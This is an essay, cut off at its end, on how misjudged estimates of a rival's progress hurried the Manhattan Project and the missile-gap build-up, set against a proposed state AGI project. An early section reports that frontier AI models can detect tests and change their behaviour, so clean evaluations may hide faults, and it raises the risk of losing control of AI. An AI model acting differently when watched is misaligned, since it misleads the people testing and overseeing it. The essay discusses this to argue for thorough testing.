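# How fear of a rival's progress hurries state weapons and AI projects

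## Rivals, secrecy and haste in state projects

In a state weapons project, a government chooses the goal, pays for the work and takes delivery of the result. The best-known case is the Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs during the Second World War. Frontier AI has instead been developed mostly by private companies, but some people in Washington would like to change that. In 2024, an advisory commission to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government might bring the work into one project under its direct control, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts.

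Beliefs about a foreign enemy have often set the pace of state projects, which have no commercial competitors. The Allies hurried the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, and in the late 1950s the United States hurried its missiles because it feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) conclude that such mistaken fears led the United States to rush military technologies that it did not necessarily need.

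Haste means setting a schedule so short that the project cuts or postpones testing, review or safety work, or overlaps it with production. A fast project is not necessarily hasty, because with more money and engineers it may finish sooner and still run every test.

### What the projects build

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium in a chain reaction. Most of the labour goes into making enough of the right material. Uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs, makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and separating it takes very large plants. A foreign government trying to track such a project would look for ore shipments, factories and heavy electricity use, and would try to find out where physicists were.

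An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Its builders have to make the engines, guidance and heat-resistant re-entry vehicle work together, then produce missiles in quantity and build launchers for them. An observer with radar and satellites can track the test flights, photograph the launchers and eventually count them.

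Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are stricter. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, compare it with the most competent humans rather than ordinary ones. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current methods of assessing it are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore assess the same two AI programmes and disagree in good faith about which is ahead.

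The same weakness in measurement makes it easy for a hurried project to declare a model safe too early. Firing a missile tends to reveal a faulty engine, but running an AI model may not reveal its faults. Developers train models partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. Rendall and colleagues explain that this leaves developers largely ignorant of why a model behaves as it does, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Frontier models can also frequently detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. A clean test result could therefore mean that the model is safe, or that it behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

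Telling these apart takes time. Testers have to construct situations that the model does not identify as tests, bring in outsiders to attack it, and release it to a few users before releasing it to many. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper that models the choice between racing and pausing, treats safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged deployment lower a project's risk but slow it down. Leaders facing a deadline have a strong reason to skip this work and accept a clean test result. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that safeguards that appear effective can conceal larger failures, and proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to forbid the next round of training. No state has yet run such a project, so the danger is a forecast, but it is based on observed behaviour in current models.

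### The true lead and the perceived lead

A project's true lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or capability. Its perceived lead is how far ahead its leaders believe it is, which is negative if they think they are behind. Leaders can act only on what they believe, so how much they hurry depends on the perceived lead.

Suppose a project needs three years to finish, including a final year of testing, while its rival needs five. The project can complete its tests and still finish two years ahead. But if its leaders think the rival will finish in two and a half years, they will believe they are six months behind. By their estimate, dropping the year of tests would put them six months ahead, so they may well do it, even though the rival is no closer to finishing. Leaders who overestimate their lead may make the opposite mistake, taking their time over tests and finishing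 second.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that how hard the United States would race depends mainly on the size of its lead over China, with a bigger lead weakening the incentive. That seems right, though Washington would have to estimate its lead and allow for theft. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model works, could close much of the gap without doing the research. Forethought therefore discounts the American lead for the chance that China steals the weights, and a nervous government might discount it much further.

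### Competitors in a market and rivals abroad

A company can usually judge its position more easily than a state project can. Its competitors advertise their prices and sell products that anyone can buy and test, and its customers show what they think by staying or leaving. Competition can still produce haste, since it pushes firms to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. But Forethought also lists ways it can help safety. Developers have a motive to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and they will build safer products if buyers want them and can tell the difference.

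Hostile states lack most of the information that competing firms have about each other. They cannot buy an enemy's missiles on the open market. A government may hide a weak programme as carefully as a strong one, so its silence does not show which it has, and its public boasts are weak evidence. As War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains, analysts have to decide how much weight to give a leader's words, alongside his material capabilities and past behaviour, when he has strong incentives to posture, bluff or deceive. The stakes also differ. A firm that falls behind loses revenue and may close, while a government that falls behind in weapons fears defeat, and even a small chance of defeat is hard to ignore.

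AI is currently somewhere between these conditions. American and Chinese companies release models that the other side can try, and Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They expect racing to bring more secrecy. A state project that stopped selling its models would probably speed this up, because foreigners could no longer judge its progress by using them.

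### Capability, intention and the worst case

A rival's capability is what it could do with the weapons, people and industry it has or could soon have, and its intention is what its leaders mean to do. Intelligence officers treat the two differently because factories are easier to detect than plans. According to the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, an estimate's end product is a statement of enemy capabilities, to which the officer adds the relative likelihood of each course of action where the information allows.

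States in a technological race must also judge whether a rival is trying to build the technology at all, and how hard. A country with capable physicists, uranium and heavy industry could attempt an atomic bomb, but its government may not have ordered one. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI.

Leaders can easily treat what a rival could do as evidence of what it intends to do. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, gives an example from 1950 in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The CIA had judged that even a stock of 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviet leaders to attack. NSC 68, the policy paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War that April, ignored this judgement. It used the forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs by mid-1954 to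 make that date the new moment of greatest danger, though no one had shown that the Soviet Union planned to act then. Two months later the CIA, under pressure, gave up its judgement too.

When evidence is scarce, analysts and planners may make a worst-case estimate, assuming that a rival has done everything the evidence does not rule out. Robert McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, defended a version of this practice in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, saying that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" for intentions as well as capabilities. He believed that the Soviet Union was not seeking the power to destroy America's retaliatory forces in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would maintain its forces whatever the answer.

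Planners who fear a rival's progress take little comfort from a lack of evidence for it. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, from the mid-1960s, reported no sign of a Soviet programme to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. It also said that the United States might not see such a programme until about three years before the Soviet Union deployed the weapons in force. A planner who had to order American weapons more than three years ahead would therefore have to decide before seeing that evidence.

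If hurrying a project would prevent a rival from winning, it is worthwhile only when *p* × *D* is greater than *H*, where *p* is the probability that the rival is close enough to win otherwise, *D* is the loss if it does win, and *H* is the expected loss from skipping tests to save time. Garthoff writes that Cold War estimators believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". In effect, they assumed that *H* was close to zero, which makes even a small *p* a reason to hurry. That assumption is doubtful for weapons that can fail or explode by accident. It is more doubtful for AGI if Rendall and colleagues are right that a race could end with people losing control of the technology altogether, because *H* might then be as large as *D*.

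According to Garthoff, the estimators treated the Soviet threat as fixed and rarely considered that Soviet programmes might partly be a response to American ones. A build-up based on an exaggerated estimate could therefore help create the threat that the estimate described.

### From evidence to haste

The process begins with evidence about a rival, which is usually incomplete. Analysts use it to estimate the rival's progress, and leaders who conclude that their lead is small or that they are behind set a short schedule. Managers cut testing to meet it. Better evidence later leads analysts to correct the estimate, and the government then slows down, carries on as before or finds a new reason to keep the same pace.

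Each step can fail to lead to the next. In the United States, the second step often produces a formal National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgement by the intelligence agencies, any of which can record its dissent. Leaders do not have to accept the estimate, and a project's pace depends on how far ahead the people who control its schedule believe the rival to be. In his memorandum to Johnson, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have 600 to 700 operational missile launchers in fiscal year 1968, while the NIE gave 514 to 582.

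Not every bad estimate affects a schedule. Garthoff lists several American errors from the 1950s. For example, the agencies expected too few Soviet medium bombers and too many submarines. He judges that none of these errors had an important influence on national policy. Showing that a mistaken estimate caused haste therefore requires identifying the decision it changed.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States accelerated its bomber and ballistic missile programmes. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter described this response two years later in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay carried by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He thought it was misconceived because it confused deterring an attack with matching the enemy's ability to make one. Programmes under this kind of pressure often develop, produce and deploy a weapon at the same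 time, a practice called concurrency, so engineers discover faults in weapons that soldiers already have.

A government may learn quickly, or only after years, that it has misjudged a rival's progress. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that within weeks of taking office in 1961 he found the missile gap to be "exactly the reverse" of what people had believed. By then the American programmes had been running at their faster pace for some time. A government that learns of such a mistake still has to decide what to do with the factories and contracts it has paid for.

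### Other causes, and justified fears

A state may hurry a project for reasons that have little to do with a rival's progress, such as a war already under way, the ambitions of an armed service or the interests of a contractor. Rendall and colleagues recall past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups already wanted to build when they estimated the threat, so better intelligence might have made no difference. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating the people who track foreign AI programmes from the people who build the American one, in case the builders overstate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

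The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) objects more broadly to what it calls the action-reaction narrative, in which American programmes provoke foreign ones and American restraint would end the race. It says this account goes largely unchallenged because few people know the history of the US-Soviet competition. The objection has force against explanations of a whole arms race by mutual reaction, but less against the narrower claim that a belief about a rival shortened a particular project's schedule. That claim can be true even if the rival would have kept building anyway.

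The fear may also have been justified. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, distinguishes build-ups that a state's security environment requires from those it does not. If a rival really is close, and its victory would be disastrous, the state may be right to accept less testing. An estimate of a rival's progress that proved wrong may still have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time, so a fair judgement needs to compare it with both what analysts could have known and what the rival was doing.

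The most useful evidence comes from moments when a state revised its estimate of a rival's progress. If a project slows after news that the rival is weak, fear of the rival was probably driving it. If the pace holds, something else was driving it by then, though fear may still have played a part at the start. A programme begun out of fear acquires a budget, as well as staff and supporters who may want it to continue for their own reasons.

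## How the Allies judged the German atomic bomb project

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. Within weeks, physicists elsewhere saw that this might make a bomb possible. Those who had fled Hitler were the most alarmed, because they knew the regime and the scientists it could call on. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had trained in Berlin and now worked in New York, drafted a warning to President Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigrés in Britain, also feared a German bomb.

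The Allies had evidence that Germany was interested in uranium, but none that it was building a bomb. In his dissertation on American atomic intelligence, the historian Vince Houghton lists the evidence that had reached the United States. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published an article on the technical use of nuclear energy, then a simpler version in a newspaper. Germany stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Americans returning from Europe that summer described a large group at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin trying to separate uranium-235. Werner Heisenberg, whom physicists everywhere expected to lead any German project, toured American universities the same summer and refused every job they offered him. Most of his hosts concluded that he meant to serve his country in the coming war. *The Nazi Atomic Bomb* (Preston, 2016) quotes an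 American newspaper report of May 1940 that Germany had ordered every scientist in the field to work only on uranium.

The fear of a German bomb was partly justified in 1939. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* dates the German uranium programme from April of that year, months before Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt. Germany's conquests in 1940 then gave it a large stock of Belgian uranium, a French cyclotron (a machine for studying nuclear reactions) and a Norwegian plant that was the world's largest producer of heavy water, which some reactors need.

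Even so, the American government did not hurry. Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant was $6,000, and by November 1941 the United States had spent only about $300,000 on fission research. Americans had known most of these facts for years when their alarm became acute in the summer of 1942. Houghton argues that this happened because American scientists had just convinced themselves that a bomb would work, and so had to assume that Heisenberg could build one too.

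### Compton's memo

Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium. On 22 June 1942 he wrote to warn Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The Americans planned to have their own bombs a year later, so by Compton's estimate they were a year behind.

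Two colleagues made similar estimates that week. Eugene Wigner, a theoretical physicist, used the American plan for producing uranium-235 and plutonium to estimate that the Germans would have enough for a bomb in the summer of 1943. The chemist Harold Urey wrote to Bush that an American separation plant would take two years to build. He thought it reasonable to assume that the Germans had started a year earlier, so theirs would be running in a year.

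The Allies estimated when Germany would have a bomb by taking the date when the Americans expected to finish their own and subtracting the head start they credited to the Germans. American engineers supplied the first date, but the head start was a guess, and Houghton found guesses ranging from six months to three years. The calculation included no measure of the work going on in Germany. Intelligence analysts now call this mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival sees a problem and acts on it as you would.

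People who calculated this way also got no reassurance from faster American progress. If the Americans found a way to finish six months sooner and assumed that the Germans had found it too, both expected finish dates moved six months closer and the perceived lead stayed the same. Something like this happened in the spring of 1942, when results from Berkeley suggested that the American schedule could be shortened by as much as six months, and fear of Germany rose.

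Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues on his blog Restricted Data that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work and based his dates only on the assumption that the two sides had equal knowledge. Houghton, however, reports that in September 1941 a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer told a man named John Marshall that the Germans had got a chain reaction going. Marshall told Szilard, who told Compton in a letter of 1 June 1942. By mid-July, Compton was writing of "apparently reliable information" that the Germans had a working reactor. He guessed that it had been running for two or three months, and he wanted defences against bombs that would scatter its radioactive products over British cities. His information was probably Dessauer's story, repeated but not confirmed. The story was false, as German scientists were still trying to make a reactor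 sustain a chain reaction when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but also calls it self-serving, because Compton wanted the bomb programme to go faster and a German lead was the best argument for that. Urey had the same interest, as did James Conant and Ernest Lawrence, two other leaders of the American work who warned against underestimating the Germans. All four were estimating a threat that would be met by giving their own project more money.

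Compton wrote the memo too late for it to have launched the Manhattan Project. Five days earlier, on 17 June, Bush had asked Roosevelt for permission to move from research to production, and got it. In April, Compton had also given the government's uranium committee a purely technical case for production. The memo's clearest effect was to persuade Bush that the United States had to gather intelligence on what the Germans were doing. It is still good evidence of how the people around the decision were thinking, and Wellerstein finds that American fears peaked just as production began.

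In his search, Bush tried to work out what a German plant would look like from outside, and above all how much electricity it would use, but by September he had given up. Germany had been enlarging power stations all over its territory, and its grid could have supplied such a plant without a conspicuous new station, so he could infer almost nothing from the absence of one. In the autumn the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf proposed kidnapping Heisenberg during a visit to Zurich, with Weisskopf taking part, but the military authorities turned them down.

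On 15 December 1942, in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) told the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff that "almost no real information is available", but that it was "entirely possible" Germany was six months or a year ahead. This estimate was roughly the same as the previous June's, after half a year of looking. Bush also recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress for at least $315 million. Meanwhile, some of the Chicago scientists were so sure that Hitler would attack their city with radioactive material on Christmas Day that they sent their families to the country.

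### What Germany had decided

Compton was largely right about what the Germans knew. Wellerstein points out in Restricted Data that they were aware of the same routes to a bomb at the same time as the Americans, but they judged the work to be harder and riskier. Compton mistook this capability for an intention to build a bomb.

By the middle of 1941, German scientists had become pessimistic about both routes to a bomb, plutonium and uranium. A plutonium bomb needs a reactor to make the plutonium, and reactors of that period needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they can split more nuclei. In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly ruled out graphite, which the Americans later used successfully. That left heavy water, which was scarce and expensive. For a uranium bomb, the Germans put most of their early effort into an inefficient method of separating uranium-235,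 dropped it, and concluded that the alternatives would cost a great deal and might fail. According to the Department of Energy history, they were right, since the Americans spent years and enormous sums producing enough uranium-235 for one bomb.

In June 1942, according to Houghton, the German uranium committee decided that separating uranium was too large an undertaking for wartime and turned to reactors that might power ships. Hitler expected no atomic weapon in time to affect the war and funded rockets instead. Heisenberg later estimated that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research and perhaps 200 or 300 million on the rockets.

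German scientists also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, so they did not fear a rival. According to Restricted Data's *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), Walther Gerlach, who administered the uranium research from the end of 1943, said in captivity that they had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium. Two groups of physicists with similar knowledge came to opposite decisions in the same month, and one difference between them was that only the Americans believed they were in a race.

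After the war some of the Germans gave a more flattering explanation of their failure. The British interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones, and recorded their reactions to the news of Hiroshima. Mark Walker's history *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* traces the argument that followed. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men just to build the bomb. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker then proposed that they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Hahn did not believe him, and Erich Bagge said privately that it was absurd to claim this of them all. Heisenberg's remark about the 120,000 men fits what the German authorities did in 1942, without any appeal to conscience. Weizsäcker offered his explanation only after the Germans had learned that the Americans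 had beaten them.

Wellerstein judges that the two countries were in similar positions up to 1942, while according to the Department of Energy history, the Americans began pulling far ahead in about 1941. Koeth (2019), in *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle*, still credits Germany with a two-year lead at the outset, as many Americans did during the war. But Germany's formal programme began only a few months after news of fission had spread worldwide, and by 1940 Heisenberg's experiments were about level with Enrico Fermi's in New York. Compton's June 1942 estimate that Germany was a year ahead was therefore wrong by at least a year. The error grew from then on because the Americans were accelerating their programme when the Germans decided not to accelerate theirs.

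### The British conclusion

British intelligence had better sources, including networks in Germany and the neutral countries and an informant, the Austrian chemist Paul Rosbaud, who worked for the scientific publisher Springer and knew many of the physicists. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. According to Restricted Data, they believed this because they could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily and saw no attempt to build industry on the scale a wartime bomb would require.

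Some of the most telling evidence was in printed lecture lists. In an interview published by the American Institute of Physics, a physicist who had been in wartime England recalls losing faith in official scientific intelligence and turning to the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, which listed the physics lectures at each German university every semester. The lists showed nearly all the German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. He thought the Germans could hardly have faked this, since people in each town would have noticed if a professor was not giving the lectures under his name. A similar list from Britain or the United States would have looked quite different, because so many physicists there had left for war work.

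R. V. Jones, a physicist in British intelligence, drew a similar conclusion because German scientists were still publishing research on fission. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), he reached it independently of Rosbaud, whose reports agreed with it, and German physicists working in Norway let slip much the same thing that summer.

This method was better than Compton's, although it also relied on indirect signs. If Germany had been building a bomb, it is likely that Heisenberg would have been harder to trace, the lecture lists would have had gaps, and a censor would have stopped the papers. No single sign was conclusive, since a professor can lecture and still design a reactor. But several signs from separate sources all suggested that Germany was not building a bomb, whereas the American figures of 1942 all came from one assumption.

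### Groves's standard of proof

The British passed their conclusion to Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. Since September 1943 he had also directed all American intelligence on foreign atomic work. On 17 January 1944 he replied to Field Marshal Sir John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington. Groves agreed that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon and that the "indirect and negative evidence" supported this view, but he would not accept it as final. Agents had repeatedly reported that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. These facts, he wrote, "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely disregard the danger.

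Germany had uranium, and its scientists had looked into a bomb in 1939. Both facts fitted a small reactor programme as well as a bomb programme, so they did little to show which of the two Germany had. Germany was also accumulating heavy water, which The New York Review of Books counts among the "disquieting" hints of 1943, but this too could have served either purpose. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped that year and brought the Allies a drawing of Heisenberg's reactor, but the scientists at Los Alamos were not sure what to make of it.

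A little probability shows why British reports alone could not satisfy Groves. Let *p* be the chance, before any search, that Germany has a bomb programme, and let *d* be the chance that the Allies would have detected such a programme by now if it existed. If they have found nothing, the remaining chance is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose that *p*, the probability of a German programme before any search, was one half. If the Allies had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a programme, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9 per cent. If they had only a 30 per cent chance, it is still about 41 per cent. It falls to zero only when *d*, the chance of detection, equals one. These numbers are invented, but they show how Groves and the British could read the same reports and still disagree about the danger, because they disagreed about how likely British intelligence was to detect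 a programme.

The Manhattan Project itself gave the Allies fairly clear evidence about the German project. As its plants grew, it became harder to believe that Germany could spare the resources for anything similar under Allied bombing, or hide it. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos, always allowed that the Germans might have found a way to enrich uranium in a kitchen sink. His caution had some basis, because the gas centrifuge separates uranium more cheaply than the methods the Americans used, and they never got it to work during the war.

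With so much at stake, even a 9 per cent chance was reason enough to keep watching and building. But his standard justifies the same response at 41 per cent, at 9 per cent and at a fraction of one per cent. A government can use it to decide when to close the question, but not how fast a project should go. Wellerstein observes in Restricted Data that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the prospect of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it "could be used to justify nearly anything".

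Groves's civilian superiors were less strict, and by the summer of 1944 they thought the United States was ahead. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that they "had been in a serious race" early in the effort, when the Germans were probably ahead. Bush, who was there, noted that he thought the Americans were "probably now well ahead" because of the heavy bombing of German industry. He seems to have believed that the bombing had held back a serious rival, but Germany had not been one for two years.

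### The Alsos mission

A lack of evidence could not settle how far the Germans had got, so in the autumn of 1943 the army set up a mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the Allied armies into Europe and seize whatever would show their progress. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had known Heisenberg since the 1920s, became its scientific chief. The scientists studied captured papers to work out which people and laboratories mattered, and the soldiers then went to get them, sometimes ahead of the front line. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes Goudsmit's view that speed was essential. A team that arrived first found documents before anyone could destroy or alter them, and questioned witnesses before they could prepare their answers.

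The mission began in Italy in December 1943 and found little. Two physicists there, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, had done no atomic work for the Germans and thought a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose cyclotron the Germans had used, said the Germans had made little progress. He named several Germans who had worked in his laboratory, but the Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that many of his questioners did not entirely trust him. The Americans also tested river water for radioactivity, because a large reactor cooled by the river might have contaminated it.

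The breakthrough came at Strasbourg in late November 1944. Weizsäcker, who had held a post at the university there, had left for Germany, but his papers, calculations and letters were still in the city. According to The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023), the team also pulled unburned scraps of scientific papers from a stove chimney. Big Think reports that Goudsmit read the documents by candlelight while shells were still falling. He concluded that "Germany had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" in any reasonable time. The papers were stronger evidence than earlier reports because they showed that the German work was still at the research stage, whereas an agent could say only that he had seen no factory.

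Goudsmit later called this evidence irrefutable, but at the time he was less sure and wanted further investigation to confirm it. Groves praised the Strasbourg papers in a letter to Allied headquarters but does not seem to have been fully convinced either. Others thought the matter settled, including the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos around the end of the year.

Alsos entered Germany in February 1945. By then it also aimed to keep German scientists and uranium out of Soviet hands. In April it found the last German reactor in the village of Haigerloch. The reactor contained 664 cubes of uranium and had come close to a chain reaction. The same month, Groves's men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of what Germany had taken from Belgium in 1940. Groves told General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, that while the ore stayed hidden "we could not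 be sure" that Germany was not preparing atomic weapons. He thought its capture "definitely" removed that possibility. Germany's possession of the ore was one of the two facts that Groves had wanted explained away in January 1944. Nobody ever explained it, and it troubled him until the Allies captured the ore fifteen months later.

Historians accept the Alsos mission's main finding, with some reservations about how much it saw. In a note to his article on Restricted Data, Wellerstein says it is not entirely clear that Alsos got everything right. He is not convinced by the German historian Rainer Karlsch's final thesis, that Germany tested a small nuclear device, but he thinks documents Karlsch discovered show limits to what Alsos was able to find. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a compilation that argues for a much more advanced German programme, reports that many Alsos papers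 from Goudsmit's files remain classified. Claims of a more advanced programme have circulated for decades, and the Department of Energy history cautions that two earlier books making them have no footnotes and rely heavily on supposition.

In June 1945 Heisenberg complained to the British officer in charge of the prisoners that their experiments had gone much further than the captured papers showed. He had a motive for saying so, because he suspected that the Allies were judging the prisoners' value by those papers. Less than two months later, when he heard about Hiroshima, his first reaction was that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms.

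The Alsos mission's account of why the Germans failed has held up less well. Goudsmit argued in his book *Alsos* that Heisenberg's claim not to have wanted a bomb was an excuse invented after the war. The London Review of Books' *War on Heisenberg* sides with later writers who hold that the German physicists wanted a reactor, not a bomb, and mentions that Goudsmit wrote to Heisenberg to apologise for maligning him. Big Think repeats the older idea that the Germans did not realise how to refine uranium-235, which is hard to reconcile with a committee having considered the methods and rejected them as too expensive. These disputes do not affect the finding that mattered for the race, that Germany had no bomb, because Alsos could establish it from what German scientists had done without knowing their motives.

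### Flyorov and the silent journals

Weak evidence can also lead to a correct guess that a rival is at work. In 1940 Szilard had persuaded physicists in the United States to stop publishing their results on fission, so that Germany could not use them. This partly worked, since the Germans never learned from the journals that they were wrong about graphite. But anyone who had been following the subject could also see that the papers had stopped.

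Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. By the usual account, he was serving as an air force lieutenant early in 1942 when he got into a university library and looked through the foreign journals for responses to his work. He found no responses and no new American papers on fission, and the leading names in the field had stopped appearing. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had made the subject secret because it was working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. It is uncertain how much his letter influenced Stalin, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the British work.

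Jones saw German physicists publishing as usual and inferred that they had no secret programme, while Flyorov inferred that the Americans had one because their physicists had fallen silent. Both men knew what normal activity looked like in a small and talkative profession, so they could tell whether it had changed. Compton never applied this test to the Germans, though German journals still reached neutral countries and his colleagues suggested in late 1942 that someone go to Switzerland to collect them.

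Flyorov could not tell from the absence of papers how big the American project was. Szilard's ban on publication began as a precaution, when the government was spending almost nothing on uranium, and the papers would still have been missing from the journals if the work had stayed small. A Soviet reader who made the same inference a year earlier would have been right that the Americans were hiding something, but could easily have imagined a crash programme that did not yet exist.

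## How the missile gap was estimated and disproved

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but hid its missile sites, and American analysts had few ways of checking the boasts. Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. They called this supposed difference the missile gap.

The missile gap was always a forecast, based on comparing the missiles the United States had scheduled with those analysts expected the Soviet Union to have, according to the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles, its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. In a National Intelligence Estimate that November, the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500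 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme.

### The bomber gap

The agencies had made a similar mistake about bombers. In July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air display reported seeing 28 Bisons, new Soviet jet bombers that might be able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had flown, and raised its forecasts. The 1956 NIE predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past twice, but nobody has confirmed that they did.

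The display seemed to confirm a calculation the Air Force was already making. The Bison factory was in Moscow, where attachés could watch finished planes take off. Analysts worked out its floor space from wartime German reconnaissance photographs. They assumed it ran two shifts, that its workers would speed up with practice as American workers did, and that the Soviet Union would open a second plant. From this they estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. American target studies had also found that it would need about 500 bombers to destroy the targets that analysts believed it wanted to hit. Kaplan argues that the analysts then accepted any evidence that fit this belief about Soviet aims, whatever other evidence suggested.

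Economists at the CIA, led by Edward Proctor, found the error by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The Air Force assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the numbers in the attachés' photographs ran from 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, with none in between. Other markings showed when each plane was made, and the dates left too little time for the factory to have built the missing ones. Proctor's team concluded that the batches were of five, so the Soviet Union was building about half as many Bisons as the NIE projected. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

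Two of the agencies' estimates, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the number of Soviet heavy bombers and tankers far below 500. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (NIE 11-8-60, August 1960) gave a total of 135. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) gave 180 to 205, including about a hundred Bisons.

The agencies gave up the bomber forecast only after Sputnik, when they could say that the Soviet Union had switched to missiles. They could therefore keep believing that it was building a force large enough to destroy American nuclear power. The first big missile forecast used the same number as the bomber forecast, 500. Kaplan writes that Air Force intelligence "essentially changed" bombers to ICBMs and kept the old total. He relies mostly on interviews for this period, and analysts could have reached a round number like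 500 twice by coincidence, but they had no solid evidence for it either time.

### A real missile and a false claim

The Soviet Union did have an ICBM, and announced a successful test on 26 August 1957. Two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Sputnik followed on 4 October. American analysts called the missile the SS-6 and learned a good deal about it by tracking its flights with radar and intercepting its radio signals. In 1959 an expert panel correctly estimated that it weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead.

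The analysts knew much less about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union was building. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" in a February 1961 note, which appears in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He would have preferred to give no numbers, and wrote that the analysts could have waited if the weapon had mattered less. They gave precise figures, even though the evidence was weakest on this question, because they thought the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer.

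The highest forecast came soon after Sputnik. In *SNIE 11-10-57*, a special estimate issued in December 1957, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 500 ICBMs by mid-1960 or mid-1961, earlier than they had judged a month before. They also suspected it was already running a crash programme.

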